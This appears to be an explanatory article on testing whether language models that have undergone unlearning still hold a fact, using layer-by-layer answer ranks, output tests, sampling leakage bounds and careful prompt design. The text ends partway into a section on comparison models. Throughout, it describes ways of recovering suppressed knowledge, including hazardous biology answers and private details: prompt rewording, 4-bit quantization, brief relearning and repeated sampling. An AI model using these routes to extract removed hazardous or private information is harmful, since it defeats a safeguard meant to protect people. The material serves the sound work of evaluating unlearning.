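# Ranking the correct answer across layers to test whether an unlearned model still holds a fact

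## What unlearning is, and what it means for a fact to remain

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never learned from some part of its training data. The material may be private details about a person, passages from copyrighted books, or knowledge with dangerous uses. In principle, a developer could delete the material and retrain the model from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls this generally infeasible for language models, because of the scale of the data and because outside auditors can't access it. Most methods therefore alter the trained model, and most evaluations then ask it questions.

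Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but after someone applies an unlearning method, it responds "I don't know". The part of the network that supplied "Paris" may have lost the association, or it may still supply "Paris" while a later part cancels it. "Paris" may also have dropped from first to second place among the candidate next words, just behind the first word of a refusal. A user sees the same reply in every case, but the fact is much easier to recover in some cases than in others. One way to tell them apart is to convert the model's internal state at each layer into a ranked list of candidate next words and record the rank of "Paris".

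### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at one token position as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and m(l) comes from the MLP, a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Once a layer has added something that favours "Paris", it stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that points the other way.

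After the last layer L, the model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W, the unembedding. The product is a list of scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into the next-token distribution:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so sorting tokens by logit or by probability gives the same list. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

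The model predicts the next token from the last position of the prompt, so that is where one looks for "Paris". The answer may reach that position only in later layers. Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, corrupted the subject's name in each, and restored single hidden states to see which ones brought back the right answer. Restoring states had a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and in the final layers at the end of the prompt. They hypothesize that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last position. If they are right, "Paris" is unlikely to appear at the end of the prompt in early layers, even in a model that holds the fact.

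### How unlearning methods act

An unlearning method starts with the original model and a forget set, which contains the facts or texts the method is meant to remove. It usually also has a retain set, which contains what the model should keep.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights so that the prediction error on the forget set goes up. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that on its own it soon wrecks the model, which ends in gibberish, because the error has no upper limit and the updates do not shrink once an answer has become improbable. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each forget-set answer as a response that a user rejected. It minimises the average of

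(2/β) · log(1 + (p_new / p_orig)^β)

where p_new and p_orig are the probabilities that the changed and the original model give to the answer. The push on an answer fades as p_new falls well below p_orig. As β approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent.

Another approach is to train the model to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions, sometimes with the true answer marked as the worse of two responses.

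*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) as pushing the hidden states of forget-set tokens towards one fixed random vector while keeping those of retain-set tokens close to the original model's. RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper on hazardous knowledge. An early version of that paper used a method that steered the states along the difference between a "novice" and an "expert" prompt, and updated the weights of only three neighbouring layers.

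Editing methods are narrower still. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, computes a new value for one subject and relation and writes it into a single MLP matrix, so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Rome". Its successor, MEMIT, makes many such edits at once across several layers. Editing aims to replace an answer, whereas unlearning doesn't need a replacement. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested what remains of the old association.

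Gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training all have objectives defined on output probabilities. Any internal change that lowers the relevant probabilities will satisfy them, so it is hard to infer the internal result from the method. *SoK* (2025), a survey that sorts methods by intention, associates gradient ascent with attempts at removal, while *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) describes it as acting mainly on outputs. Both descriptions can be correct, since the first concerns the method's aim and the second its effect. RMU does specify a change in the hidden states, but moving a state towards a random vector does not obviously remove the fact from it.

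### Suppression, erasure and the retain model

The standard for real forgetting is a third model, the retain model, which is trained without the forget set. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as making a model behave like the retain model. Exact unlearning, as Xu and colleagues describe it, is stricter. It requires unlearning and retraining to produce the same distribution of parameters, which agreement on a finite set of prompts cannot establish.

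Training a retain model for the Eiffel Tower is impractical. A developer would have to find and delete every page that places the tower in Paris or lets a reader work it out, then repeat all of pretraining. Peleg and colleagues conclude that there is no true oracle for what a model knows. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *TOFU* by using invented facts. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, and trained existing models on them. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. None of them appeared in any pretraining corpus, so a retain model requires only a short training run on the remaining authors.

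A retain model is needed as a baseline because a model that never learned a fact can still rank the correct answer high. A model trained on no text about the Eiffel Tower would still predict a city after "the city of", might treat "Eiffel" as a French-sounding name, and could well score "Paris" above nearly every other token. Whether the fact remains therefore depends on how far the unlearned model still differs from the retain model.

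A fact is erased if it is no more recoverable from the unlearned model than from a retain model. It is suppressed if it no longer reaches the output but can still be recovered with the right method. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, adds a level between behavioural suppression and true forgetting, at which the internal representation of the fact is weaker and the fact can be only partly recovered.

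*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can in principle suppress a fact without erasing it. Suppose the hidden state encodes a fact along some direction v, and a shift along v raises every logit by the same amount. Softmax cancels the shift, so the output distribution does not change. The paper's theorem also covers directions for which this is only nearly true. If ε measures how unevenly a shift along v moves the logits, the information about the fact that reaches the output is at most proportional to ε², while the lower bound on the information in the hidden state does not depend on ε. The theorem relies on assumptions about the noise in the hidden state, and it shows only that such suppression is possible. Whether NPO or any other method works this way is an empirical question. A test that reads hidden states through the model's own unembedding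 could miss a fact stored this way, because a shift along v has as little effect on the relative logits in the test as in normal use.

### Readable, usable, restorable

"The fact is still in there" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

A fact is readable if a fixed decoder, meaning one that nobody has trained on the forgotten facts, finds it in a hidden state. The decoder used here is the logit lens, which applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate layer instead of the last. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a separate decoder for each layer on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. When asked what year a certain stag party took place, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. This single example is weak evidence, since a trained decoder might produce a plausible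 year without using information from the model. Their broader results, in which such decoders recovered forget-set content that no longer appeared in the outputs of models unlearned with several methods, are stronger evidence.

A fact is usable if later layers can turn the hidden state into the answer. The unlearned model no longer gives the answer, so its own later layers evidently do not do this. Activation patching therefore uses the original model's later layers, by copying the unlearned model's hidden state into a run of the original model and measuring the change in its output.

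A fact is restorable if brief further training brings it back faster than the same training would teach it to a retain model. The comparison is needed because any model learns something from being shown the material.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports a case in which a fact was usable but hardly readable. The answer was "historical fiction", from the TOFU data, and the model had been unlearned with a form of "I don't know" training. Erasure was scored from 0 (fully intact) to 1 (as absent as in the retain model). Reading the unlearned model's hidden states through the fixed unembedding gave 0.801, while patching them into the original model gave 0.209. Their explanation is that unlearning had rotated or distorted the states so that they no longer matched the unembedding, but the original model's remaining layers could still correct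 them.

The same example contains a smaller mismatch in the opposite direction. Applying the unembedding at layer 5 already gave log-probabilities for the answer that differed by 0.375 between the original model and the retain model. However, replacing the original model's state at that layer with the retain model's lowered the answer's log-probability by no more than 0.05, the threshold below which Lee and colleagues disregard a layer. Some information about the answer was readable at layer 5, but the output barely depended on it, perhaps because later layers could still retrieve the answer from earlier tokens.

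Restorability can differ from both. If a method scrambles the hidden states at one layer, neither the original model's later layers nor the unembedding may be able to recover the fact from them, even though the weights below that layer still hold the association. A little training could then undo the scrambling. Relearning experiments do show rapid recovery. In one test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model unlearned with NPO went from 0.3 to 41.5 on a measure of verbatim recall, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Their result tables include no retain model, so they don't show how much of that rise was new learning. Lee and colleagues made the comparison on TOFU and found that unlearned models regained their answers far faster than the retain model learned them.

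Ranking the correct answer at each layer with the model's own unembedding tests readability directly. Conclusions about the other two properties require further argument or tests.

### Which way rank counts

The rank of an answer token is its place when all vocabulary tokens are sorted by score, highest first:

rank = 1 + the number of tokens with a higher score

The token at rank 1 is the one the model would output if it always took the most probable token. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token at rank 500 is far from being the model's answer, but it is still in the top 0.5%. An answer's rank profile is the list of its ranks from the first layer to the last.

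"Low rank" is best avoided because it can mean a small number, which is good for the answer, or a low place in the list, which is bad for it. "Near the top" and "far down" are unambiguous. Papers on unlearning also use "rank" in the linear algebra sense, where it is the number of independent directions in a matrix. ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing because the matrix it adds to the weights has only one such direction. The "effective rank" in the work of Peleg and colleagues likewise measures how many directions a set of hidden-state vectors spreads over.

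## What tests of a model's answers can and cannot show

Most evaluations of unlearning use output-level tests, which examine only the text a model generates or its final token probabilities. Qiu and colleagues sort the measures in use into ten categories, from checking whether a reply contains the right answer to estimating whether a passage was in the training data. Each measure misses different failures, so a fact can survive unlearning, or the model can break down, with little effect on the score.

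### Scoring the text

In the simplest test, evaluators ask the model a question and check its reply. Generated-answer accuracy is the share of replies that match the reference answer word for word or contain a keyword such as "Paris". Evaluators usually use greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most probable token at every step. A search for "Paris" would miss "the French capital", so some evaluators instead compute an entailment score, using a second model to judge whether the reply implies the reference answer.

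None of these scores can distinguish a model that has forgotten a fact from one that can no longer write coherent text. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as forgotten if the reply left out the key names or contradicted the reference answer. On a set of simulated private details, a Llama 2 model trained with gradient ascent to forget them got a perfect forgetting score of 1.00, but GPT-4o rated the fluency of the same replies at 1.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, which means they were gibberish.

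ROUGE-L measures word overlap between a reply and a reference answer. Its recall version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Paris", the reply "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome" scores 8/9, or 0.89, while "Paris" scores 1/9, or 0.11. The wrong answer scores higher because every word has the same weight.

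The results of Xu, Zhao and colleagues show something similar. Their method trains a model to give vague but relevant answers. Its replies overlapped more with the references than those of one NPO variant (ROUGE-L of 0.30 against 0.24), so by that measure it had forgotten less, but by their count of facts it had forgotten more (88% against 82%). They devised the count alongside the method, so the comparison between methods needs some caution. One would expect the two measures to disagree when a reply repeats the wording of the question but leaves out the sensitive part.

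### Scoring the probabilities

Other tests read the model's probabilities directly. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator lists four options after the question and counts the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest logit as the model's answer. Guessing is right 25% of the time, so a correct answer may be luck. The test uses only the order of the four logits, so it records the same failure whether the correct letter was a close second or all four letters became improbable. But Qiu and colleagues note that a list of options can work as an attack, because the model has to choose one and can't make up an answer instead.

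The answer probability is the chance that the model would produce the whole reference answer:

p(answer | question) = Π p(y(t) | question, y(1), …, y(t−1))

Here y(t) is the answer's token at position t. To score it, the evaluator feeds in the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. The measure shows a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 that accuracy might miss. But a small value has several possible explanations. "Paris" may have a probability of 0.001 because the model no longer associates the city with the tower, or because it now starts nearly every reply with "I don't know", even though it still ranks "Paris" above every other city.

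The Truth Ratio, which Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU, compares the likelihood of the correct answer with that of incorrect answers to the same question. A model that lacks the fact should assign them about equal likelihood. Evaluators can compare the distribution of ratios across the whole forget set with the retain model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. That comparison ignores which question each ratio came from, so a few intact facts can go unnoticed among many forgotten ones. The ratio also depends on which wrong answers are chosen. If unlearning makes one of them more likely, the ratio changes even when the probability of the correct answer stays the same.

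A membership inference attack estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. Some attacks use the average prediction error over the text, while Min-K% Prob uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Because a fact can appear in thousands of texts, a model could lose every trace of one web page about the Eiffel Tower and still place the tower in Paris. Qiu and colleagues report another drawback, that these attacks typically require training many "shadow" models for comparison. Attacks that use only the model's own prediction error don't need shadow models.

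### One reply and many replies

Suppose an unlearned model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first token of a refusal and 0.3 to "Paris". Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, so the model scores zero for accuracy on this fact, just as it would if "Paris" ranked 50,000th.

Deployed systems commonly sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and this model would then answer "Paris" in about three replies out of ten. In general, if each reply reveals a fact with probability p, the chance that at least one of k replies does so is

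1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 64, this comes to 96%.

Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax, so a lower T favours the top token more strongly. A token that is twice as probable as the runner-up at T = 1 becomes 32 times as probable at T = 0.2. If those two tokens were the only candidates, the runner-up would still appear in about one in 33 replies.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the expected score of the most revealing of k replies:

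leak@k = E[max(S(1), …, S(k))]

Each S is the score of one reply, between 0 and 1, on a measure such as ROUGE-L or entailment. In one example, the correct answer is a number from a news article. Models unlearned by three methods all failed to give the number under greedy decoding, but each gave it at least once in 64 samples at a temperature of 0.2.

A retain model, which had never trained on the article, also gave a useless greedy reply but produced the correct number among its 64 samples. The number was short and close to another number in the question, so a lucky guess is plausible. Sampling can therefore show that a model can still produce an answer, but a comparison with a retain model is needed to show whether the answer comes from the forgotten material.

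Across three benchmarks, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply with k for almost every method, but the methods ranked in mostly the same order as under greedy decoding. This suggests that a greedy test can badly understate how much a model leaks and still show which methods leak less.

A small probability on a single token may matter so much because, once sampling produces the first token of a sensitive answer, the model often continues with the rest at high confidence. An answer of several tokens may therefore be hidden mainly by the low probability of its first token.

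Sampling can also put a limit on the risk. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, count how many of n sampled replies reveal a fact and calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next one will, which holds with confidence 1 − α. When none of the n replies reveals it, their bound simplifies to

1 − α^(1/n)

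If a model replies to a prompt a hundred times without revealing the fact, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it reveals the fact in less than about 3% of replies to that prompt. A thousand such replies lower this limit to about 0.3%.

Scholten and colleagues propose two ways to reduce such leaks. One trains the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens when answering forget-set questions, and the other adjusts the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the model sample a runner-up less often, but it doesn't change the ranking, because every logit is divided by the same positive number. A model could therefore pass a strict sampling test with "Paris" still at rank 2.

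Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled replies during unlearning and added the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, this brought leakage close to zero, even with 128 replies per question. The method trains against the kind of leak that the test counts, so the result is good evidence about the model's replies but much weaker evidence about what remains inside the model.

### Rank in the final layer

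Final-layer rank is the answer token's position in the list from which the model draws its next token. According to Qiu and colleagues, ranks are more practical than probabilities because they are more evenly spread, whereas probabilities vary so much between tokens that their averages are unstable. Rank also shows how close the correct answer is to the top of the list, while accuracy counts the model as wrong whether that answer ranks 2nd or 50,000th.

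Nicholas Carlini and others turned rank into a measure of memorisation in 2019, which they called exposure. If R is a set of candidate answers, and the model ranks them all by likelihood, then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Exposure falls by one point each time the rank doubles. The candidates were originally whole strings, such as every possible value of a secret number, but the same formula works for single tokens with the vocabulary as R. With 100,000 tokens, exposure is 16.6 at rank 1, 15.6 at rank 2, 7.6 at rank 500 and 1 at rank 50,000. Qiu and colleagues regard exposure as a version of the Truth Ratio that compares ranks instead of likelihoods.

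Another summary, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1/rank over the test questions. An answer at rank 2 contributes 0.5 and one at rank 500 contributes 0.002, so the measure barely distinguishes rank 500 from rank 50,000. It is useful for testing whether correct answers are near the top of the ranking. Exposure is better for tracking an answer that starts far down the ranking and moves up.

"Paris" may rank low at the final layer even though an earlier layer favoured it, because any cancellation inside the model has already happened by then. Applying the logit lens after every layer gives the whole rank profile, which ends with the final-layer rank.

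### Do unlearned models hide answers through format?

A model can also fail a test by answering in the wrong form. When asked to choose between A, B, C and D, it may refuse or begin an explanation, and a program that looks for a letter will find none. If this were the main reason for low scores after unlearning, the models might still know the answers.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, examined this possibility with eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They used the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. They measured output accuracy from the token the model produced, with a score of 25% for any reply that wasn't one of the four answer letters. They measured logit accuracy from the letter with the highest logit, whatever token the model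 produced. If a model still ranked the correct letter highest of the four but replied in the wrong format, its logit accuracy should be higher than its output accuracy.

The two measures agreed closely. Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% on both measures after RMU. Only 37% of the RMU model's replies were a letter, and 39% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues at first take this as support for the idea that unlearning acts mainly on the output, but the other replies are evidence against it. When the model didn't reply with a letter, the letter with the highest logit was correct only 25% of the time, no better than guessing. RMU may have had the least effect on the questions that the model still answered with a letter, which would explain both accuracy figures.

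The two measures agree partly because of how they are scored. If the model's most probable token is one of the four letters, that letter also has the highest logit of the four, so the measures give the same result. They can differ only when a reply is in the wrong format, and for RMU those replies showed no sign of hidden answers. This is good evidence against concealment through format, but facts could still be hidden in some other way, because logit accuracy compares only the four letters at the last layer and does not record where the correct answer ranks in the whole vocabulary.

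Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the correct option from the hidden state at a given layer. After RMU, the probes recovered nothing meaningful. But after ELM (erasure of language memory), which trains a model to answer as a novice would, some changes to the text around a question restored much of the lost accuracy in the output, the logits and the probes. No other method showed a comparable recovery in its answers. On the original questions, ELM had scored about 30% on both output and logit accuracy, so close agreement between the two does not imply that the facts are gone.

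### The same wrong option, different open answers

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP, using both multiple choice and open answers. On one multiple-choice question, the original Llama 3 model correctly chose B, while the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose D. In their open answers, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment, and the RMU model produced ordinary English words that did not answer the question.

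The logits also differed. NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, so its choice of D means very little, since D was only the least improbable of the four. RMU had kept a pattern closer to the original model's but changed the order of the options. A multiple-choice score counts both results the same way. The rank of B in the whole vocabulary would probably distinguish them, because B moves much less when likely tokens are reordered than when the logits of all four letters collapse.

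The full results show the same gap between test formats. NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27% on multiple choice, close to guessing. In open answers, 70% of the original model's replies implied the reference answer, compared with 2% for NPO and 16% for RMU. Fan and colleagues gave each model two examples of the expected answer format, so it is less likely that the models misunderstood the task. Two other judging models produced a similar pattern.

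NPO's 2% probably reflects some damage to generation, because the NPO model also did much worse than the RMU model on open-ended tasks unrelated to the forget set, including instruction following and arithmetic problems. The gap between the two scores therefore can't be attributed entirely to NPO removing more knowledge. RMU's 16% shows more clearly that a model can perform at the level of guessing on multiple choice and still state some of the answers in its own words. The comparison has no retain model, so it is unknown how many of those answers a model trained without the hazardous material would also have given.

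Xu, Zhao and colleagues listed the five most probable next tokens before and after unlearning. The original Llama 2 model had spread its probability over several tokens. After NPO, its second most probable token had become the most probable. This is a poor outcome if that token also begins a sensitive answer, as it may when the same private detail can be phrased in two ways. Gradient ascent kept pushing down whichever tokens were most probable until the top candidates looked random. A Gemma 2 model had started with a single dominant token, and unlearning flattened its distribution instead.

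The token lists show how a model can fail an exact-match test while staying close to a private answer, but they include only the top five tokens. Once the original first choice drops off the list, it could be at rank 6 or rank 20,000, and finding out which requires ranking it against the whole vocabulary.

### What an output-level test establishes

An output-level test shows how a model behaves on the tested prompts, with the tested weights and decoding settings. Changing any of these can change the result. Fan and colleagues measured how much of a set of books a model retained after unlearning with NPO. The score rose from 2.1 to 30.3 when they stored each weight in 4 bits, but hardly changed with 8-bit weights. On WMDP, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 28% in both formats. Compression does not always bring a fact back, but no one could have predicted either outcome from a test of the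 full-precision model.

Wei, Niu and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* that direct questions overstate forgetting, because the model may still hold other facts that imply the missing one. For example, a model may no longer state that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still state that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. To test for this, they collect related facts from the unlearned model and have a second model judge whether the target fact follows from them.

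If a developer wants nobody to learn the fact from the model, unlearning has failed when users can still infer it from related facts. If the aim is to match a retain model, those related facts may be harmless, since a model that had never seen the sentence "Mount Fuji is a volcano" could still know about the crater and support the same inference.

For some purposes, a model's behaviour is what matters. A company that offers a model only through a chat service and must keep a customer's phone number out of its replies needs to know how often the number appears. Sampling many replies to realistic prompts, with a bound like the one from Scholten and colleagues, is a better way to find out than reading the model's hidden states. If the company later publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can compress the model, train it further or examine its layers, and the earlier test of its replies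 does not cover any of these.

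## Choosing the facts, the prompts and the comparison models

A rank profile depends on the fact, the wording of the prompt and how the tokeniser splits the answer, as well as on what unlearning did to the model. An evaluator should therefore use the original model to choose the facts, prompts and answer spellings before running the unlearned one. Otherwise they can easily find a prompt or spelling that gives the result they hoped for.

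### Keep only facts that the original model knows

A model can't forget a fact it never knew. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether editing deletes facts from GPT-J, an openly available language model. They used only facts that GPT-J already knew, which they defined as those where the answer appeared in the text it generated from the prompt. By this measure, GPT-J knew 34% of the single-token facts in CounterFact, a set of factual statements, and 25% of those in zsRE, a set of short questions based on Wikipedia.

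Without this filter, unlearning looks more effective than it is. If the original model knows 34 of 100 facts and unlearning hides 17 of those, the true forgetting rate is 17 out of 34, or 50%. But the rate looks like 83%, because the unlearned model also fails on the 66 facts that the original model didn't know. The median rank can mislead in the same way. With 66 unknown facts in the set, it will probably come from a fact the model never knew, so it can be far down even if unlearning did nothing.

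Facts the model never knew do further harm if the unlearning method trains on them. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model some of the facts about TOFU's invented authors and then applied gradient ascent. Sixty steps on facts it had learned lowered the average probability of its answers about other authors from 0.995 to 0.658. When they added an equal number of facts it had never seen, the average fell to 0.412. The learned facts they wanted to remove ended at almost the same level in both cases (0.312 and 0.292). The additional facts therefore mostly damaged the model, and such damage can also lower a correct answer's rank. In their survey, Xu and colleagues warn that automatically generated forget sets also need checking against each model.

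One correct reply may be a lucky guess. Kim and colleagues require a model to answer consistently across random samples before they call a fact memorised. Their definition also covers consistent wrong answers, so an evaluator running a rank test must also require the answer to be correct.

A retain model allows a second filter. Lee and colleagues dropped 6 of 400 TOFU questions because replacing the original model's hidden states with the retain model's made almost no difference to the answer at any layer. If hidden states from a model that wasn't trained on the fact support the answer equally well, the question can't test whether unlearning worked. Neither filter should use the unlearned model's results, because keeping only the facts whose answers it still ranks near the top would decide the outcome in advance.

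### Write a prompt with one right answer

"The Eiffel Tower is in" has two correct continuations, "Paris" and "France". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, uses this example to explain why its dataset mostly avoids such prompts. If "Paris" falls from rank 1 to rank 2 because "France" now ranks first, the model has not forgotten the fact. Adding "the city of" to the end of the prompt removes the ambiguity.

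The prompt should indicate the type of answer without giving the answer away. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) applies this rule when selecting test facts. Most models would complete "The Eiffel Tower, the pride of the French capital, is in the city of" with "Paris" whether or not they know where the tower is. The paper's selection instructions also caution against names that several people share, such as one belonging to both a basketball player and a machine learning researcher.

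Relations with few possible answers are also poor choices. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, studied 28 relations, including which gender a first name suggests and which continent a landmark is on. The gender relation has only two answers in their data, so even a model that had truly lost the association would rank the right one near the top.

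### Choose the answer token

Most tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so "Paris" and " Paris" are different tokens with different ranks. In Llama 3.1, for example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both forms on multiple-choice questions across 15 models and found that the choice changed accuracy by up to 11%. Scores were nearly always better with the space inside the answer token. For a rank test, this means ending the prompt without a space and ranking " Paris".

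Numbers can be an exception. Llama 3.1 splits " 1" into a space and a digit, so the first token of " 1889" is a bare space, which would rank high whatever the number is. The space then belongs in the prompt. Chat models often begin a reply directly after a marker or a line break, so the answer may have no leading space. The safest procedure is to let the original model answer and record the token it produces.

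Capitalization can also change how a tokenizer splits a word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hawaii", which Llama 2 splits into two tokens with a capital H and four without.

Some answers have several correct names, such as "the Netherlands" and "Holland". An evaluator can list the accepted names beforehand and use the one that ranks highest. This favours answers with many names, because each extra name is another chance of a good rank. The wrong answers used for comparison therefore need equally long lists.

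A first token that several answers share is a more serious problem. When Rohweder and colleagues asked the model OLMo-3-7B which university people had attended, its next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. For someone who went to the University of Chicago, a first token at rank 1 is almost no evidence of whether the model knows that. The remedy is to move the shared words into the prompt, so that it ends with "attended the University of", and rank " Chicago". *Summing Up the Facts* keeps only answers that the first token mostly identifies and drops those whose first token is a single character.

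### Answers of several tokens

Single-token answers are the simplest to test, and Patil and colleagues used only these. But *X-FACTR* (2020), which presents a multilingual test of factual knowledge, argues that leaving out longer names biases a benchmark, because many common entities, such as the United States, take more than one token. Which answers fit in a single token also depends on the tokeniser, so two models can have different sets of facts.

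Teacher forcing makes it possible to test answers longer than one token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure, which joins the question and the reference answer into one input and runs the model on it once. The model predicts the next token at each position, so the prediction at the last prompt token gives the rank of the first answer token, the prediction at the first answer token gives the rank of the second, and so on.

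The answer span should contain only the words that state the fact. A TOFU reply may read "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul, South Korea", and any fluent model can predict "was born in". Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark where the factual part of each answer begins, then scored only that part, here "Seoul, South Korea", and treated everything before it as context. Moving the opening words into the prompt also avoids a problem at the start of a reply, where a model may rank "I" or "The" first just because it is starting a full sentence or a refusal. After "was born in", the next word should be a place.

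Even within the span, later tokens are much easier to predict. Suppose the prompt is "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and the answer is "New York City". To rank " New" near the top, the model needs some information about where the statue is. Once teacher forcing has supplied " New", any model trained on English text is likely to rank " York" high, and then " City" after " New York". A model that had lost the fact might give the three tokens ranks of 5,000, 2 and 1. The median rank would be 2 and the mean reciprocal rank 0.50, so the model would appear to hold the fact even though the only informative token ranked 5,000th.

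In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer to track answers across the layers of ordinary models. The answers were one to three tokens long, and the models had got them right. The second and third tokens moved near the top of the ranking at much earlier layers than the first. Averaging the ranks over the whole answer would therefore make the fact appear to emerge earlier than it does.

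*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) discusses the same weakness in training, called the "Clever Hans cheat" after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. A model given part of the answer can copy the easy continuation without learning to make the decision that started it.

Results from one unlearned model show how much this can inflate a score. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) planted texts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and then applied NPO. The share that the model reproduced under greedy decoding fell from 1.00 to 0.60, but under teacher forcing the correct token still ranked first at 96% of positions. The paper does not treat the higher figure as a measure of recall, because there was no comparison with shuffled texts or texts about the wrong author. Some of those tokens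 would be easy to predict even for a model that had never seen the text.

The test should therefore usually rank the answer's first token, or the first distinctive one where several answers begin the same way. Later tokens are worth recording separately. If the unlearned model ranks " York" much higher than a retain model does when the preceding token is " New", that is still informative, because one sampled token can bring back the rest of an answer. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, sampling "1" greatly raised the probability of "3" and "years".

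### Read at the last prompt token

Evaluators normally read at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the answer there. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", that token is "of". In a chat format, it is usually the end of the marker that opens the model's turn, unless the evaluator has supplied the start of a reply. When prompts of different lengths run in one batch, software may add padding at the end, so the evaluator must read at the last real token.

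The hidden state at "Tower" doesn't have to hold "Paris" in a form that the unembedding can read, because the next word is "is". Hidden states there also change in ways unrelated to unlearning. These are both reasons not to read at "Tower", even though experiments by Meng and colleagues suggest that middle layers recall facts at the end of the subject's name.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. They then tested the probes on CounterFact prompts that the models answered correctly. At the last token of the subject's name, accuracy on that token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers, which didn't happen at other tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes would soon be unable to identify either word from the state at "Wars", perhaps because the model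 replaces the two words with a representation of the film series.

These models held the facts and had not undergone unlearning. A poor reading at the end of "Eiffel Tower" in an unlearned model therefore may not be caused by unlearning. The probes tested for the words in the name, not for facts about the thing it names, so their failure doesn't show that the facts were gone either.

Rohweder and colleagues did look for facts at that position in OLMo-3-7B, using a decoder that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. The decoder's top five tokens included the correct country for 71% of cities, but the correct headquarters for only 2% of companies. OLMo may not know all of those headquarters, but the difference suggests that readings at a name depend heavily on the relation. Anyone who takes readings there should at least take the same readings from the original model.

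### Comparison models and control prompts

The first comparison is with the original model, before unlearning. If the logit lens ranks "Paris" near the top only in the original model's final layer, its absence from the unlearned model's earlier layers is not evidence of erasure. This comparison rules out a prompt or reading method that would have failed on any model.

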